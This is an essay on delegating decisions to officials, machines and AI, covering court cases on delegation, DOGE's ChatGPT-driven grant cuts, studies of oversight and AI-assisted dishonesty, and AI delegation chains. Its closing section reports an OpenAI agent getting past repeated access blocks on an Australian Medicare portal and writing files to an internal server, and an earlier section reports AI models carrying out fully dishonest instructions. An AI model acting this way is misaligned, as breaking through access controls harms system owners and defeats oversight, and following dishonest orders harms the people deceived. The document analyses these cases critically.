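The judge has less freedom than Arthur because she was given her power to use for other people. She was chosen for her training and independence, and if she passes the power on, the people affected lose the protection of that choice. They also need to know whom to ask for reasons and where to appeal. So an official, a trustee or a company director needs good grounds for expecting a better result from a delegate, permission to delegate, and the ability to answer for what the delegate does.

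### Passing on a power

Courts in common-law countries presume that a person who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. The English case *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953) concerned local boards that had the legal power to discipline dock workers. The London board left discipline to its port manager, who suspended some of the men. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect. It didn't matter whether the manager had been right, because the board had no authority to delegate the decision to him.

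In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected that a civil servant, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory during the war. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. He must also answer for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

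The Carltona principle has limits. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams was convicted and imprisoned for trying to escape. The UK Supreme Court quashed his convictions in 2020, because the legislation had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention personally. The court took the seriousness of detention without trial as one sign that Parliament had intended this.

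It is doubtful whether the principle covers software, because a minister cannot question or discipline a program as he can an official who works under him. Legislators have sometimes settled the matter. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

### Deciding on somebody else's orders

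An official can also give up a power without formally delegating it, by signing whatever someone else tells her to sign. Lawyers call this acting under dictation. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission, explaining that he would not release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister, though free to ask for his colleague's opinion and give it great weight, had given him a veto.

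In 2026, an American court dealt with a more complicated case, over the Trump administration's cancellation the previous year of more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Congress had carefully divided the power to award these grants, as McMahon (2026) explains in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens. The council can let the chairperson decide alone on applications for $30,000 or less, but it must review those decisions, and together they can't commit more than 10% of the year's funds.

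Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) decided which National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to cancel, although Congress had given DOGE no role in those grants. According to the law firm LCW, the court found that DOGE staff had overridden the recommendations of the NEH's own leaders. Judge McMahon ruled that the staff had acted without legal authority and that the cancellations were unconstitutional.

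Past chairpersons had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. They were not acting under dictation, because they had good reason to trust the peer review behind the recommendations and could still refuse. An official may always agree with her adviser because the advice is very good. Whether she is acting under dictation depends on what would have happened if she had disagreed.

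The DOGE staff did not read the grants closely. Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that they pasted descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. The Miami Herald reported that one of the employees testified he hadn't defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

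The government argued that its exchange with ChatGPT had not tainted the final decisions. The court took this as an attempt to blame the chatbot and rejected the argument. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

### A decision nobody made

When a machine produces something that nobody meant, it is harder to say who made the decision. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about $1,157,000, including about $335,000 in interest. He asked the tax office to cancel the interest and discussed his debt with one of its officers. The officer then typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge".

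Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. The officer had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. According to Accountants Daily, he couldn't have changed the text or the interest figure in the system.

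In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest. In their view, an official makes a decision only if he reaches a conclusion in his own mind and then expresses it outwardly, and nobody had reached the conclusion that the letter appeared to express.

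Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the court should ask whether an authorised officer had been doing his normal work and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, the tax office could not have disowned it merely because the officer had meant something else. Kerr added that machines increasingly make decisions without human thought, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

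The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this. The Tax Institute (2018) notes that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal.

Kerr's view seems better for deciding who must answer. Under the majority's test, an office that pays less attention to its letters is less bound by them, and the person who receives a letter can't tell whether anyone thought about it. The majority's test does have an advantage when the machine's mistake hurts the citizen, since someone who receives a false demand for money might be glad to hear that nobody has decided he owes it. But he can protect himself equally well on Kerr's view by asking a court to overturn the decision as a bad one. Kerr could also allow for obvious mistakes. If the letter had offered to settle the debt for $8, Pintarich should have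 known that something was wrong.

### A score that settles the matter

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to determine which step in a process shared between two companies was the decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

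This mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the lender's decision were the only one, and a member of its staff took part in it, the rule would not cover SCHUFA's calculation. The woman could not get an explanation from the lender either, since lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA works out its scores.

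The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always turned down applicants with low scores. Under Article 22, calculating the score is therefore unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

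A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. This is awkward for SCHUFA, which can't see how each bank uses the score. But it fits how delegation works, since an adviser becomes a delegate when the person receiving the advice stops deciding.

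The two courts were interpreting different laws, but their approaches lead to very different results when a program sends a refusal that nobody has read.

| Approach | What makes something a decision | A refusal that nobody has read |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in Pintarich | Someone reaches a conclusion and expresses it | Not a decision, unless legislation provides otherwise |
| Kerr's dissent | An authorised body does something in its normal work that others would take for a decision | The body's own decision |
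| CJEU in the SCHUFA case | An act or result has a significant effect on someone | An automated decision, lawful only under an exception |

A later case made it harder for companies to withhold explanations by claiming trade secrecy. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

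### What the human has to do

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision based on a contract or on their consent can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve the decision without reviewing it. European regulators' guidelines from 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

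The EU's AI Act (2024) also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for the tendency to trust them too much, and overrule or stop them. High-risk systems include many that score borrowers, mark exams or sort job applications. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone most of them until December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when companies may automate decisions.

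Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been able to automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement".

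Both systems therefore depend on what a human reviewer does. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He fears that human oversight makes governments more comfortable using bad algorithms and lets them blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

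A right to human intervention after an objection seems easier to defend than a human check on every decision. A person who objects, like the patient with the unrecorded allergy, often has information the system lacked, so the reviewer gets new evidence and doesn't have to spot the mistake alone.

### Directors and lawyers

Some professionals are allowed to rely on others much more than officials are. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided the company selected the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the expert is competent to judge the matter. A director can therefore approve a merger without personally valuing the company.

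Directors who rely on others must still pay attention. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors agreed to sell a company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, without reading any valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court held them liable for gross negligence. In Australia, the directors of the Centro property group approved accounts that listed about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Their auditors had also missed the mistake, but in *ASIC v Healey* (2011) the court held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves.

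The Delaware law protects reliance on a "person", so a board that relies directly on a chatbot's valuation probably can't claim that protection. A board that hires a competent valuer who uses AI is in a stronger position, because the valuer has checked the AI's work or can at least be sued for not checking it.

Courts give lawyers less freedom to rely on others' work without checking it. Steven Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, his firm and his colleague Peter LoDuca had to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. LoDuca had not used ChatGPT, but he had signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and had not read the cases cited. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

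An English solicitor made a similar mistake in 2025, in a claim against Qatar National Bank. He used legal research that his client had done with AI, without checking it. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist. The High Court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and referred him to his regulator.

These rules seem to depend on how hard the work is to check. A director can't redo a valuation without learning the valuer's profession, but any lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists. The lawyer also vouches for the citation to a judge, who relies on it. By the same reasoning, lawyers might one day be allowed to trust a citation checker with an excellent record, though they would still have to judge whether the case supports their argument.

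### When use becomes abdication

In *From delegation to moral abdication*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) proposes a general test for AI that classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. He looks at the prompts people write, because two uses that look alike on the screen can divide the work very differently. The table applies his two dimensions to invented examples of automated grading, one of his case studies.

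| | Teacher supplies the material | Model relies on what it learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Little judgement delegated | "List which of these six points the essay covers" | "What are the usual objections to this argument?" |
| Much judgement delegated | "Mark this essay using my rubric and sample answer" | "What mark does this essay deserve?" |

Mühlhoff argues that people should use language models only as tools. In his view, users must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, he warns, delegation risks becoming moral abdication.

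His other case study concerns a public body that uses AI to end contracts, and ProPublica describes a similar case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A DOGE employee, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that told an AI model to flag contracts for cancellation unless they were "directly supporting patient care". The model flagged a contract for internet service, which the department needs. Neither Lavingia nor the model had enough information to judge what the department could do without.

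The department replied that its own staff review each contract several times before cancelling it. If those reviewers know what the contracts are for and can easily keep one, the program has only suggested where to look. But if they have to get through 76,000 contracts in a hurry and explain every one they keep, the program has made most of the decisions. Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, raises a related worry in *Abdicated Judgment* about AI that evaluates suppliers' bids, because American procurement law presumes that a human does this.

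### When human review makes things worse

Mühlhoff's requirement of independent judgement can make decisions worse when the machine is better than the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. In the earlier example, a doctor who reviewed an AI's diagnoses reduced the number of correct ones from 80 to 77.

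Grading may be heading the same way. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, 2026) measured how closely 27 AI models' marks on German law exams matched an expert's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a sample solution and a rubric, the best result was 0.91 in public law but only 0.60 in criminal law. A university could reasonably treat the two subjects differently.

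Suppose that examiners who adjust the program's marks in public law usually make them less accurate. If the university requires them to use their own judgement on every paper, some students will get less accurate marks so that the examiners can say they decided. The examiner may also take the blame for a system she had little power to control, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

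The university can judge the program instead of each paper. It can compare the program's marks with those of several examiners before deciding whether to use it, re-mark a random sample of papers each year, and withdraw the program from subjects where it does badly. The university can then justify relying on the program and answer for that choice, even though nobody has judged each paper independently. Mühlhoff's conditions seem right if they apply to the whole practice, but they are too strict if they apply to each decision.

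But a student who fails may want to know what was wrong with her answer, and she can't learn that from the program's good record. An examiner could look at the mark and think of reasons for it, but as the choice blindness experiments showed, people are good at explaining choices they never made. It would be better to give the student the program's assessment against each part of the rubric and, if she appeals, to have an examiner mark the paper without seeing the original result. This would take far less work than reviewing every paper. The university seems to owe her at least this much when the exam can end her legal career, though a machine-marked multiple-choice quiz doesn't need such an elaborate process.

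### Letting a machine do the cheating

People may delegate a decision because they don't want to answer for it. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine.

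The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote a rule for each result, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Others picked a set of examples from honest or dishonest people for the machine to learn from. A third group set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to write explicit rules, and only 12% to 16% when they used the dial. The rate for people who picked examples fell between the rates for rules and the dial. The results were similar whether people had to delegate or could choose to.

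Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has written down a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only set a goal. Perhaps some participants also didn't think hard about what the machine would do to reach that goal. This is a problem for ordinary uses of AI, because people usually give it goals. A manager who tells an AI system to "get the sales figures up" has neither asked it to mislead customers nor ruled that out.

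Köbis and colleagues also had people write plain-language instructions for either a human or an AI model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the AI models were much more likely than humans to carry them out. A human delegate can refuse, which gives some protection to the people the cheating would harm. Warnings built into the AI models reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it, and explicit bans on the particular kind of cheating worked best. Newer models may refuse more often.

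Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. Participants could involve ChatGPT, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program to isolate the effect of treating the AI as responsible. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it.

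ChatGPT carried out the transfer by telling the stranger a code needed for the payment. It didn't have to judge what was fair, so these participants had little to gain from its judgement. They seem to have wanted not to act alone in doing something they felt bad about. People who normally cared more about others were the most likely to involve it, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the lower payments don't by themselves show that it made anyone meaner. People who had already decided to keep most of the money may have had more reason to use it. Either way, asking ChatGPT to deliver the message should not reduce their responsibility, because they knew what would happen and chose it.

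### Chains of AI delegates

AI systems now delegate to each other, which makes it harder to tell who decided what. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to get all her wedding guests to confirm by tonight. The assistant tells a second system to contact them until they reply. That system tells a third to phone every ten minutes, and her grandmother's phone rings until midnight. Each new instruction was a fairly natural reading of the one before it, but the woman would never have agreed to the last one.

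*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains such failures with a term from research on organisations. People who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without thinking critically. An AI system's zone includes nearly everything that its safety training and instructions don't forbid. In a long chain of delegation, each system may act as an "unthinking router", passing on a misunderstanding that none of them was trained to catch.

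Small errors add up quickly. If each system passes on the user's intention correctly 98% of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes, the intention survives ten steps about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) and twenty steps about 67% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and real errors might be less independent.)

Tomašev and colleagues want AI systems to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous in context, or to ask a human. But a person who gets forty questions an evening will soon approve them all without reading. The paper's distinction between reversible and irreversible tasks can help an assistant decide when to ask. It can draft an email without checking, but it should be more careful before sending one, deleting a database or making a trade. For irreversible tasks, the researchers recommend stricter "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from getting lost as work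 passes down the chain of delegation.

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sets five conditions for delegating to agentic AI. Users must authorise the delegation, and it must have clear limits. They must also be able to follow and contest what the system did, and they must keep the skills they need to supervise it. Mateescu argues that accepting a platform's general terms is not enough to authorise a delegation, and that oversight fails once a chain is too complex for users to follow or revise.

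Under these conditions, the bride's assistant should not have brought in other systems unless she had agreed to that or could easily see and stop it. The common law's presumption against passing on a delegated power seems safer here than Garcia-Godinez's more permissive rule, because an AI system that appoints another can't answer for that choice as a human proxy can. Only the user and the companies behind the systems can answer for it, and the user may not know that the second system exists.

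### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent got past repeated access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. As far as anyone knew, it did not reach personal Medicare information.

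*Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the Medicare incident was unintentional. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that the company apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks.

OpenAI had no right to enter the closed parts of the portal, so it could not have authorised the agent to enter them. The police could charge a human researcher who broke into a government server against orders, but they can't charge the agent, which leaves the people and companies that built it, ran it or gave it the task.

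Hacking laws generally require intent, which makes it hard to hold a company responsible for something none of its staff meant to happen. An Australian government review of the incident recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 contains such an offence. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty whether or not its directors knew, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

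Under a similar law for AI, courts would examine what a company did to keep its agents within their limits, such as blocking them from continuing after a site refused them access. This suits machine delegates well because the company controls those precautions even when it can't predict what an agent will do. Much would depend on which precautions courts considered adequate. Companies could satisfy too low a standard with paperwork, but they might stop running useful agents if the standard were impossibly high.

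The review also recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no new duty yet and set no date for one. The agent had broken into the portal in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, so for three months the government could not ask OpenAI to explain the break-in.
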